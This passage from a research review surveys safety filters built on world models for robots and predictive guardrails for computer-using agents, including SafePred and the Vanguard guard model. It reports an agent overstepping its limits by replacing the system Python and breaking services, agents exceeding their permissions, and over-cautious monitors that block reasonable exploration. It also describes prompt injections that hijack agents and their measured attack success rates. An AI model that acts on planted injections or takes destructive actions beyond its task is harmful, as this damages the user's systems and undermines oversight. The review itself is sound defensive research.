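A larger group of studies compares agents that learn a task and its safety limits together. Many use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach a goal or push an object while avoiding hazards. The simulator labels each violation, so model-free and model-based agents get the same safety labels and differ in whether they also learn to predict what happens next.

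SafeDreamer, which Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, tested on this benchmark, learns a world model that predicts rewards and costs as well as latents. One version simulates many action sequences at every step, keeps those whose predicted cost is within the limit, and carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the best ones. Another version trains a policy inside the model to maximise, roughly,

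reward − λ × (cost − limit)

where the weight λ rises while costs are above the limit.

After two million training steps on five camera-based tasks, the second version earned about as much reward as an earlier system, LAMBDA, with 94.3 per cent lower costs. LAMBDA also uses a world model, so this figure does not measure the benefit of having one. Huang and colleagues also compared SafeDreamer with model-free methods on two tasks with simpler sensor readings, where the model-free methods reduced their costs but earned less reward. A robot that stands still in these tasks incurs no cost, so low costs are a useful result only if the robot also makes progress on the task.

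Another of their baselines planned with the simulator, so its predictions were perfect. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its short planning horizon. It had no critic to estimate costs beyond the last simulated step. SafeDreamer has one, so in this case the critic complements the model.

Later results in *RECREG* (2026) show that a world model doesn't make an agent safe by itself. On a task called PointGoal1, an agent with a world model but no safety constraint earned an average return of 22.2 and had a violation rate of 0.0562. Three safer agents built on the same kind of model had violation rates of 0.0111, 0.0050 and 0.0038, with returns of 19.1, 17.3 and 16.7. The two safest agents cut violations by more than 90 per cent but earned over a fifth less return.

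In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) call SafeDreamer the state of the art on this benchmark's camera-based tasks, but say that methods of its type struggle when a robot has many continuous quantities to track or control. Their system combines a planner with a cautious policy, and follows the plan only if its predicted reward is at least as high as the policy's and its predicted safety cost is no higher. This gives some protection against bad plans, although both estimates come from the same learned model.

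The clearest advantage of a world model may be that the robot has fewer accidents while it learns. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports that a model-free agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe, while learning to drive. Agents that practised in a learned simulator spent none, because they never drove on the real track during training. The comparison somewhat favours the simulator, because the count excludes any driving on grass in the recordings used to build it, and the model-free agent was trained to maximise its return without a separate instruction to stay off the grass.

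Latyshev and colleagues describe a conflict that no training method fully avoids. A model may need data from unsafe states to predict what happens in them, but collecting that data means letting the robot enter those states.

### When the model predicts an escape that does not exist

Gaps in the data can make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the simulated car's world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right, so it would have restricted the car more than necessary.

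The error is more dangerous when the training data lacks failures. Seo and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep out of two regions. The training data never shows it entering one of them. When they used the world model to simulate driving into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. World models tend to produce scenes like those in their training data, which here meant a safe scene. The reachability computation makes this worse because it searches for the action with the best predicted outcome. If the model predicts an impossible escape for one action in a hundred, the computation will select that action and classify the state as safe.

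Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train five or ten small networks on the same recordings to predict the next latent. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to agree where there are plenty of data and differ where there are few. Each network also estimates how random the outcome is, and the filter discounts that randomness. For a coin toss, all the networks might predict a 50 per cent chance of heads. The outcome is uncertain, but the predictions agree, so that uncertainty would not make the filter intervene.

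Conformal calibration on familiar recordings sets the threshold for disagreement. This limits how often the filter flags a familiar sequence by mistake, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one. The program adds every step above the threshold to the failure set and derives the unsafe set again, so the robot also avoids situations that would force it into unfamiliar ones later. If even the backup action is too unfamiliar, the system can stop and ask for help.

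Seo and colleagues tested when this helps by training filters for a simulated car on 1,000 expert drives that never entered the unsafe set, plus a varying number of random drives. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Random drives added | Share of data showing failure | Original latent filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
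|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Measuring uncertainty makes up for much of the missing failure data, but it adds nothing once the data cover failures well. It is therefore most useful for robots whose failures are too expensive to record in large numbers.

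In the block-pulling task, the robot failed in 20 per cent of attempts with the new filter, compared with 30 per cent with the original. The new filter also intervened in 38 per cent of steps instead of 7, and the robot ran out of time in 8 per cent of attempts instead of 1. The difference in failures was greater for a robot that had learned the task by imitation. That robot failed in 44 per cent of attempts without a filter, 51 per cent with the original filter and 15 per cent with the new one, though with the new filter it left 28 per cent unfinished. The increase in failures with the original filter suggests that a filter can cause accidents when it overrides a robot on the basis of wrong predictions.

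Seo and colleagues then had a real robot arm play Jenga, in which a player pulls blocks from a tower without knocking it down. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had each toppled the tower. It fell in 82 per cent of replays with the original filter and 8 per cent with the new one. The blocks were always in roughly the same arrangement, so this doesn't show how well either filter would work on a different tower.

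### Measuring the model's errors as they happen

Disagreement between networks can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as it had in the training data. The images and steering commands resembled those in the training data, and all the networks had learned the normal speed, so they agreed as closely inside the patch as outside it. The uncertainty-aware filter did not react in time, and the car crashed.

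Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error directly at each step by comparing the latent the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new observation. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction. The filter searches the ball for the latent with the lowest V and intervenes if that value is too low. When the car entered the slippery patch, the errors grew, the ball expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time.

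The filter adjusts the radius through a tolerance, and a lower tolerance means a larger radius. In the experiments, the target is for one error in five to exceed the radius. The tolerance starts at 0.2, falls by 0.04 after each error that exceeds the radius, and rises by 0.01 after each one that doesn't. A calibrated upper limit keeps the ball from growing so large that it includes many latents that correspond to no possible scene. The radius starts at this limit, so the filter is most cautious when it has little data.

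They also tested the filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed successful and failed throws with four filters. All four rescued many of the failed throws under familiar conditions. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the adaptive and uncertainty-aware filters still rescued many, while the other two mostly failed. When the observations arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others.

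The results were more mixed in a simulated task with a fragile vase. When the researchers changed the timing of the model or delayed its observations, the uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures but often left the robot stalled, and the adaptive filter had the highest success rate. Cao and Bansal reasonably count an unfinished task as less serious than a broken vase, so which filter is better depends partly on how much a delay matters.

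The adaptive filter can respond only after the model has made an error. That is enough for a car that slides for several steps before it reaches an obstacle, but not if the accident happens at the first bad prediction. The filter's statistical guarantee is also weak. With the settings for the vase task, it allows errors to exceed the radius in 30 per cent of steps, plus another 17 percentage points in a run of 100 steps. The guarantee also holds only if the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter makes the robot act in ways it never did during calibration.

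### Changing the constraint while the robot is running

The filters described so far must be retrained for each new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user specify the failure with a picture. For example, someone who wants a sweeping robot to keep chocolates out of one corner of a table can show it a photograph of chocolates in that corner.

AnySafe replaces the failure classifier with a measure of how similar the current latent is to the latent of the picture. During training, it picks observations at random from the recordings and treats each one as the failure to avoid, so the network learns V for a family of constraints. Conformal calibration determines how similar a scene must be to the picture to count as a failure, and the user can choose a stricter setting to make the robot keep a greater distance.

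This flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly in a simulated car test. AnySafe scored an F1 of 0.971 over 50 different constraints, compared with 0.980 for a latent filter trained for a single one. On a real sweeping arm, it kept the chocolates at the required distance from the forbidden region in more than 98 per cent of the recorded states. Agrawal and colleagues also trained three ordinary filters, each for a different region of the table. AnySafe reacted when the forbidden region lay between two of these regions, but none of the ordinary filters did.

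The method still depends on labels, because two latents can be similar for reasons unrelated to safety. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the world model's latents directly in the car test, balanced accuracy fell from 0.942 to 0.755. They therefore trained another network to judge similarity by position. For the sweeping arm, they used 300 sequences with labelled object positions. A user can easily change where the chocolates must not go, but a constraint on how roughly the robot handles them would need different labels. The picture must also show a kind of scene that was in the world model's training data.

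## Where should the safety labels enter a robot's learned model?

In AnySafe, two latents could be similar for reasons unrelated to safety. A filter has a worse problem when the latent omits the danger entirely. Developers train a world model mainly to predict, and it can predict well while discarding something safety depends on, such as an obstacle that most actions never touch. A failure classifier that takes the latent as input can't recover what the encoder left out, however good its labels are.

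Developers can add safety labels to a finished world model, include them in the model's training, or use them to train a separate network. None of these helps much if the robot's sensors never recorded the relevant quantity.

### Dangers that a camera does not show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied such cases with a real robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. An infrared camera supplied the failure labels automatically. The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, then built a latent safety filter from each. In 20 trials, the arm lifted the pan every time with the colour-and-infrared filter, but only three times with the colour-only filter.

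The colour-only filter often intervened early enough, but its backup policy then left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded sequence, its world model predicted that the wax would overheat even as the arm lifted the pan away. If the model predicts overheating whether or not the arm lifts the pan, the backup policy has no basis for selecting that action.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each kind of image removes. A colour image removed 22 per cent and an infrared image 80 per cent. Classification accuracy differed much less, at 87 per cent for colour and 97 per cent for infrared, because most images were safe and a classifier could score well by rarely predicting danger.

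A third world model took only colour images as input but was trained to predict the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though the robot no longer used the infrared camera. The filter lacked good information about the current temperature, so it intervened earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The model had apparently learned from the infrared images what lifting does, but not how to tell how hot the wax is.

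Some failures are easy to recognise but hard to predict. In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera image clearly shows spilt rice, but not what is inside the bottle. When the bottle was full, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

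Conformal calibration can limit these misses, but it makes the robot more cautious. Kim and colleagues set both filters to miss about 12 per cent of spills. The camera-only filter then had to intervene whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the filter with touch. Each allowed seven spills in 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, which was harmless to tilt, the camera-only filter allowed the movement in 18 per cent of trials and the filter with touch in 60 per cent.

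### How much caution a latent forces on a filter

The rice experiment shows how much a poor latent degrades the filter, but only after the filter has been built and run. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, estimate that degradation from recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. They sort the recordings into cells of similar actions taken from similar latents. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action.

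Suppose a dataset has 800 safe actions and 200 unsafe ones, and 240 of the safe actions are in cells that also contain an unsafe one. The overlap is 240/800, or 30 per cent. A coarse filter either accepts or rejects everything in a cell, so to catch all 200 unsafe actions it must reject every cell that contains one, including the 240 safe actions in those cells. Any such filter therefore rejects at least 30 per cent of the safe actions. This bound can't be improved, because a filter that rejects only those cells rejects exactly 30 per cent.

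The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If each cell contains a single action, the overlap is zero for any latent, so the measure is useful only for comparing latents at a similar resolution. A trained classifier can also distinguish actions within a cell, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. But if the encoder gives two scenes exactly the same latent, no classifier that uses this latent can treat them differently.

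### Three places for the labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block sits in a random part of the maze. The robot's inputs are two camera images and the ball's position and speed, so only the images show the block. Each action is a series of five pushes, which the filter can replace with braking. The simulator labels an action unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

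One design trains a classifier on the latents of a world model that has already been trained. Another adds the safety labels to the world model's own training, so that the planner and the filter share a latent that should also reflect safety. The third leaves the world model unchanged and uses the labels to train a separate encoder for the filter. For each design, the researchers calibrated a classifier to miss 2 per cent of unsafe actions. The table also includes the planner without a filter and a filter that receives the block's true position from the simulator.

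| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Goals reached | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Classifier on finished world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels added to model's training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
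| True state from simulator | – | 25.9% | – | 74% | 3% | 0% |

The separate encoder's filter blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two filters did, and the planner reached as many goals with it as with no filter. The other two filters often stopped the ball before it reached the goal.

The finished world model retained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, chosen so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter built on the finished model treated both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepting it in both in 116. The filter whose world model was trained with the safety labels distinguished the two scenes in 10 per cent of the pairs, and the filter with a separate encoder did so in 86 per cent.

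A filter can have a low overall miss rate and still miss many unsafe actions of one kind. All three filters were calibrated to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions overall, and they did, but the filter on the finished model accepted 15.3 per cent of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block. Calibration limits only the average over all unsafe actions, and this filter did better on those that involved walls.

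With the separate encoder, the ball touched a wall in 6 per cent of the 150 episodes, more than with either of the other two designs, partly because its filter let the ball keep moving. The filter on the finished model stopped the ball short of the goal, without any contact, in 61 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal. The calibration also used random actions, so its 2 per cent limit may not hold for the actions a planner chooses.

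This experiment doesn't show that a separate encoder is always best, because it used one maze and one world model, and the researchers trained each of the two world-model latents only once. The designs also differed in more than where the labels entered, since the separate encoder was a different type of network and was also trained to predict how long braking would take. Information loss doesn't explain all of the difference in refusals, because the filter with the block's true position refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions, more than the separate encoder's filter did. The separate encoder may also have put the information in a form that a small classifier could use more easily.

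The type of world model probably matters too. This one was trained to predict its own next latent and the action connecting two latents, and neither task required it to reproduce the camera image. A model trained to reconstruct the whole image would have been more likely to encode the block in its latents.

Of the three designs, the separate encoder is closest to direct learning, since its filter doesn't use the world model. That makes it less flexible. Its labels record whether braking after an action would still have prevented a collision, so a developer who changes the brakes or adds a new kind of harm needs new labels. A simulator can supply these easily, but a real robot would have to risk many collisions to collect them. A latent safety filter that uses reachability needs labels only for failures that have already happened, but it also depends on what information the encoder keeps.

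Training a world model on more varied recordings can also improve its latents. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a robot world model that predicted failure poorly. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5. Further training that included recordings of drawers and doors raised AUROC from 0.634 to 0.839. Training that focused on grasping made the predictions respond most strongly to changed actions, but the robot then opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

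### Uncertainty and danger

A robot without safety labels could try to stay safe by avoiding whatever its world model predicts poorly. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on a simulated robot that crossed an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, a planner simulated 50 sequences of actions and chose the one with the lowest score, which was mainly the remaining distance to the goal plus a weighted measure of risk.

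Without a risk measure, the robot collided in 26 per cent of episodes. When the risk measure was the model's uncertainty about what would happen next, collisions rose to 30 per cent at a low penalty weight and 34 per cent at a high one. With 200 episodes per setting, chance might explain the increase, but this penalty clearly didn't make the robot much safer. At the high weight, three other risk measures did reduce collisions, to 14 per cent with a classifier trained on past collisions, 11 per cent with the predicted time to a collision, and 1 per cent with the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle.

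Uncertainty failed because a dangerous future can be easy to predict, as when a car is heading straight for a wall at close range. In Wang's arena, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, because the model could predict their motion well once the robot had detected them. The model was often least certain in open areas with little training data, so the penalty pushed the robot out of open space and towards narrow gaps.

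Improving the model's predictions didn't make the robot safer either. One model had half the prediction error of another, but the robot collided about as often using one as the other, in 12 and 14 per cent of episodes. The error is averaged over everything the model predicts, most of which doesn't affect whether the robot hits something.

Wang concludes that robots should base their estimates of risk on feedback from the world instead of signals internal to a model. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the planner still used the world model to predict where the robot would go. The most successful measure calculated the distance from each predicted position to the obstacles, which it assumed would not move. This method still derives what is unsafe from a world model, using a good definition of harm. The test also favours this method, because a collision in this arena just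 means that the distance has become too small. A robot carrying an open bag of sweets has no such sensor for spills, and would need something more like the classifier trained on past collisions.

These results don't contradict those for the uncertainty-aware filter of Seo and colleagues, because that filter detects familiar dangers with a failure classifier and uses uncertainty only for situations missing from the training data. In Wang's test, uncertainty was the planner's only indication of danger.

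What the robot is uncertain about also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) describes drones and toy cars that slow down when they are unsure how likely a collision is. This makes sense even if it would be pointless to slow down whenever the model can't predict the next sensor reading.

### Failure detectors with and without labelled failures

Uncertainty can be a better guide when a robot repeats a task it normally completes, because anything unfamiliar then suggests that something has gone wrong. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a world model's uncertainty to monitor robots, including a two-armed one that handled cables. Their monitor's failure detection rate was 3.8 per cent better than the next-best learned method's.

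Many failure detectors learn only from successful runs and treat unfamiliar situations as signs of failure. This avoids the expense and danger of collecting failures, but an unfamiliar situation isn't always a failure. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that a robot can also fail by making inconsistent plans in a scene that looks normal.

FAIL-Detect, described by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, is a detector of this type. One version learns which observations are typical of successful runs and scores less typical ones higher. Conformal calibration on successful runs sets the threshold, so the guarantee limits false alarms rather than missed failures. With the best scoring method chosen for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. These averages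 slightly overstate the accuracy a developer could expect, because the developer wouldn't know in advance which method would work best.

Xu and colleagues changed the conditions on the real robots, for example by crumpling the towel a robot had to fold and adding an unfamiliar spatula, and most of the scoring methods became less accurate. Some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but somebody has to collect those runs first.

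*SAFE* (2025) instead uses labelled failures to monitor vision-language-action models, which are large networks that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Its detector is a small network trained on such a model's internal activity during successful and failed runs. Each run needs only one label, but a failed run's label applies to every moment, including those before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector so that its highest score in a failed run exceeds its highest score in a successful one. Within each failed run, the detector is also trained to give higher scores on average after the score's sharpest rise than before it. The paper reports up to 11.7 per cent better balanced accuracy than the best earlier classifier.

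On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, *SAFE* reached an average AUROC of 0.78. The best method that used no failure labels and worked in all four test settings scored 0.71, but it slows the robot down because it samples ten possible actions at each step and measures how much they differ. In two of the four settings, at least one label-free method did slightly better than *SAFE*. FAIL-Detect's best scoring method also got 0.71, but the researchers had retrained it on failed runs as well, so this result is weak evidence about the value of labels.

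On a real robot, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and no detector scored above 0.64 on tasks it hadn't been trained on. The failures in these tasks were more varied, which the researchers suggest made a common pattern harder to learn. Labelled failures therefore seem to help with new tasks, but not enough to make a detector reliable.

Scores like these can also be misleading because many tests stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failed run continue until time runs out. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced a detector's score with a clock that used no sensors and raised an alarm once a run had lasted unusually long. They compared it with FIPER, a success-only detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) that looks for unfamiliar observations together with uncertain actions. The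 clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks, scoring 0.971 to FIPER's 0.712 on one of them.

The clock did no better than FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms, so FIPER was detecting more than elapsed time. The tests of *SAFE* mostly avoid the problem by comparing successes and failures over the same length of time within each task. FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy may be more affected. However, its best methods usually raised the alarm before an average successful run would have ended, and a clock set that early would also flag many successes.

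How developers record failures may matter as much as how many they collect. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.70 and 0.60 for monitors trained on at most 11 real failures of one task and 14 of another. Monitors trained on equally few simulated runs still had median scores between 0.86 and 1.00. The simulated robot kept going after it failed, so about two-thirds of the images from its failed runs showed the failure. On the real robot, an operator stepped in after about two seconds, and only 9 to 14 per cent of the images from failed runs showed the failure.

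Those interventions can serve as labels. *ValueFormer* (2026) compared a detector trained only on manual annotations with one also trained on the moments when a person took over from the robot. In a test on 24 runs, at the same false-alarm rate, the first detector caught 35 per cent of failures before the person took over and the second caught 95 per cent. The typical warning time was 1.2 seconds for the first and 2.4 seconds for the second.

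## Are software agents safer when their monitor predicts consequences?

Software agents can also cause harm that becomes visible only later. Suppose someone asks an agent to get a program running, and the program needs a newer version of Python. The agent replaces the version that came with the operating system. The program then runs, but the package manager and some essential services stop working because they relied on the old version. The owner may have to reinstall the operating system. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *SafePred*, based on their own observations of agents.

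A reactive guardrail, which checks only what is visible now, would probably allow the upgrade because it is routine and breaks no obvious rule. A predictive guardrail could forecast that the upgrade would break services and direct the agent to install the newer version in a separate environment, leaving the system's own copy unchanged.

This distinction is less sharp for language models than for robots. A reactive guardrail built on a language model may have learned from its general training that replacing the system's Python is a bad idea, and could block the command without writing out a forecast. Experiments need to test whether an explicit forecast adds anything.

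### Forecasts from a general language model

SafePred, a guardrail by Chen and colleagues, monitors agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A language model first turns safety documents into a list of rules, including a general one that every action must serve the user's task. Before each action, a language model acting as the world model receives these rules, the task, the agent's plan, a description of the screen, up to seven recent steps and the proposed action. It predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by doing something irreversible. It doesn't simulate later steps one at a time, which Chen and colleagues consider unreliable.

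The same model then lists the rules the action would break, and this list determines a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. WASP has 84 tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page to hijack the agent. OS-Harm has 100 tasks in desktop programs. The table compares SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, and with adding the safety rules to the agent's instructions.

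| Protection | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 63.1% | 87% | 22% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 89.3% | 61.9% | 92% | 17% |
| HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% | 93% | 24% |
| SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99% | 35% |

Most of the safety gain on WASP came from the rules, which needed no forecasts. SafePred's clearest advantage is that the agent finished more tasks, but the advice and replanning may explain that just as well as the forecasts do. Chen and colleagues also had guardrails label individual steps in recorded WASP runs. SafePred labelled 90.6 per cent correctly, HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent, and gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading classifier, 89.4 per cent.

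Prompt injections cause harm quickly, so they are a poor test of long-term forecasting. Chen and colleagues therefore chose 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, such as insecure code or a password stored in plain text. The unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of them. It followed them in all 44 with SafePred, but in only 41 when SafePred ran without its long-term forecast. The agent also followed the rules in all 44 when its instructions included a general safety warning, but it then completed only one task.

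SafePred's published completion rate for these 44 tasks repeats the figure for the whole benchmark. Subtracting the short-term results from the totals suggests that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a guard. The direct evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm therefore comes from three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

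The results also depend heavily on which model makes the forecasts. On OS-Harm, the two best forecasters gave compliance rates of 99 and 98 per cent and completion rates of 35 and 38 per cent. With the other four, compliance was 92 to 94 per cent and completion 19 to 24 per cent, about the same as with no guardrail. According to Chen and colleagues, weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for danger. One of the four was a small model they had trained on stronger models' forecasts for OS-Harm tasks, so its score may not carry over to other tasks.

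Rules may help partly by telling a model which consequences to look for. In *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested chat models on 455 pairs of a picture and an innocent question, where a straightforward answer could lead to harm. They call these next-state hazards, because the danger lies in what happens after the answer. A made-up example is a question about propping open a balcony door, paired with a picture of a toddler nearby.

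GPT-5.1 failed to recognise the hazard in 34.5 per cent of cases. When Wen and colleagues rewrote the questions to state a malicious aim, it missed only 1.5 per cent. This resembles the consequence-blindness that Wu and colleagues found in tests of alarming and innocuous wording. When given the original questions and a safety policy for the relevant kind of harm, GPT-5.1 missed 7.7 per cent. The 34.5 per cent rate is higher than it would be in everyday use, because Wen and colleagues selected cases that leading models got wrong. But the improvement shows that the model could often foresee the harm but needed a prompt to do so.

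### Training one model to forecast and to judge

General language models are not specifically trained to make forecasts that help a safety check. In *Janus*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this, then removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. This is the closest existing test of whether forecasting improves a software guardrail.

Xiong and colleagues first had AI models invent tasks, tools and, in some cases, attacks. An agent model carried out each task while another model simulated the tools. A reviewer model discarded runs that were incomplete or didn't show the intended risk. They then cut the remaining runs at important decision points. For each cut, GPT-5.5 labelled the part before it as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what happened afterwards. This produced 75,180 labelled partial runs, of which 34,100 were safe, 18,665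 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe.

The guard model, called Vanguard, started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model. During training it reads a partial run and writes eight different forecasts of what comes next. It then makes eight judgements from each forecast. A judgement earns up to 0.9 for the right label and 0.1 for the right format. A forecast earns

½ × similarity to GPT-5.5's summary + ½ × average reward of the judgements based on it

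Suppose one forecast has a similarity of 0.8 but only two of its eight judgements are right. If all eight have the right format, their average reward is 0.325, and the forecast earns 0.56. Another forecast has a similarity of 0.6, but six of its judgements are right, so it earns 0.69. Training makes a forecast more likely if it earns more than its group's average, so here it favours the second forecast, which is less accurate but more useful. Value equivalence similarly requires a model to be accurate only where the decision depends on it.

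In use, Vanguard generates one forecast before each of the agent's steps, then labels the run based on the forecast and what has happened so far. It stops the agent only if the label is "unsafe".

Xiong and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent did something harmful. On LPS-Bench, which tests computer tasks where bad planning as well as attacks can cause harm, the rate was 0.842 with no guard, 0.323 with the best competing guard and 0.075 with Vanguard. The table shows the results of changing the method. The last two columns come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with both prompt injections and harmless tasks.

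| Version of the guard | LPS-Bench: attack success | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 0.075 | 0.054 | 68.0% |
| Trained with forecasts, used without them | 0.163 | 0.078 | 55.7% |
| Trained and used without forecasts | 0.211 | 0.092 | 52.6% |
| Given a summary of the true future | 0.053 | 0.041 | 68.0% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for similarity | 0.195 | 0.089 | 35.1% |
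| Forecasts rewarded only for usefulness | 0.172 | 0.081 | 39.2% |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 0.484 | 0.104 | 63.9% |

Forecasting reduced both harmful outcomes and needless interruptions on AgentDojo, so Vanguard did more than block at a lower threshold. The difference on LPS-Bench is about 77 of 570 tasks, too many to attribute to the choice of test cases. But Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so random variation between training runs could account for some of the difference. They also didn't measure task completion on LPS-Bench, where the gain was largest.

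Another possible explanation is that any extra writing before the verdict would help. The experiment has no control for this, such as an equally long text that isn't a forecast. But the content evidently matters, since a summary of the true future gave the best results.

Training forecasting and judging separately gave much worse results on LPS-Bench than using no forecasts. Robot developers can train a world model without safety labels, then reuse it with a new definition of failure. But the software monitor's forecasts helped only when the model had learned to write and judge them together, so a developer who wants to add a new kind of harm may have to retrain both parts.

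The experiment also doesn't compare learning from labels with derivation, because every version of the guard learned from labels. GPT-5.5 wrote both those labels and the summaries of the future. The labels already took account of where a run was heading, so the version without forecasts is in effect a harm classifier trained on consequences. The comparison shows that such a classifier improves when it writes a forecast first, but it can't show that the forecasts match the real world. If the simulated tools let an agent replace the system's Python without breaking anything, Vanguard would earn a higher reward for forecasting that the upgrade is harmless.

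Vanguard also needs much of a run as input before it can protect against slow-building harm. When Xiong and colleagues gave it only the first quarter of each LPS-Bench run, attack success was 0.498. This fell to 0.279 with half the run and 0.151 with three-quarters.

### Forecasts that agents can ignore and forecasts that block

Forecasts from general models gave less consistent results in a later study. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could request one at any time, and agents that had to pass each proposed action through a gate, which forecast its consequences and blocked it if it was risky. The forecasting method followed SafePred's, and by default the same model served as agent and forecaster.

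The table gives results for four agent models in two simulated environments. The safety score for office-style digital workflows runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent exceeds its permissions or sends information where it shouldn't. Safe success, the measure for household tasks, is the percentage of runs that finish the task and pass the safety checks.

| Agent model | Digital safety: none / optional / gate | Digital completion: none / optional / gate | Household safe success: none / optional / gate |
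|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

The gate improved digital safety for all four models, though Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is small. Qwen's score without forecasts varied by 2 points across three runs of the same set-up. Optional forecasts had little effect, and agents asked for them in only 25 to 47 per cent of digital runs and at most 16 per cent of household runs.

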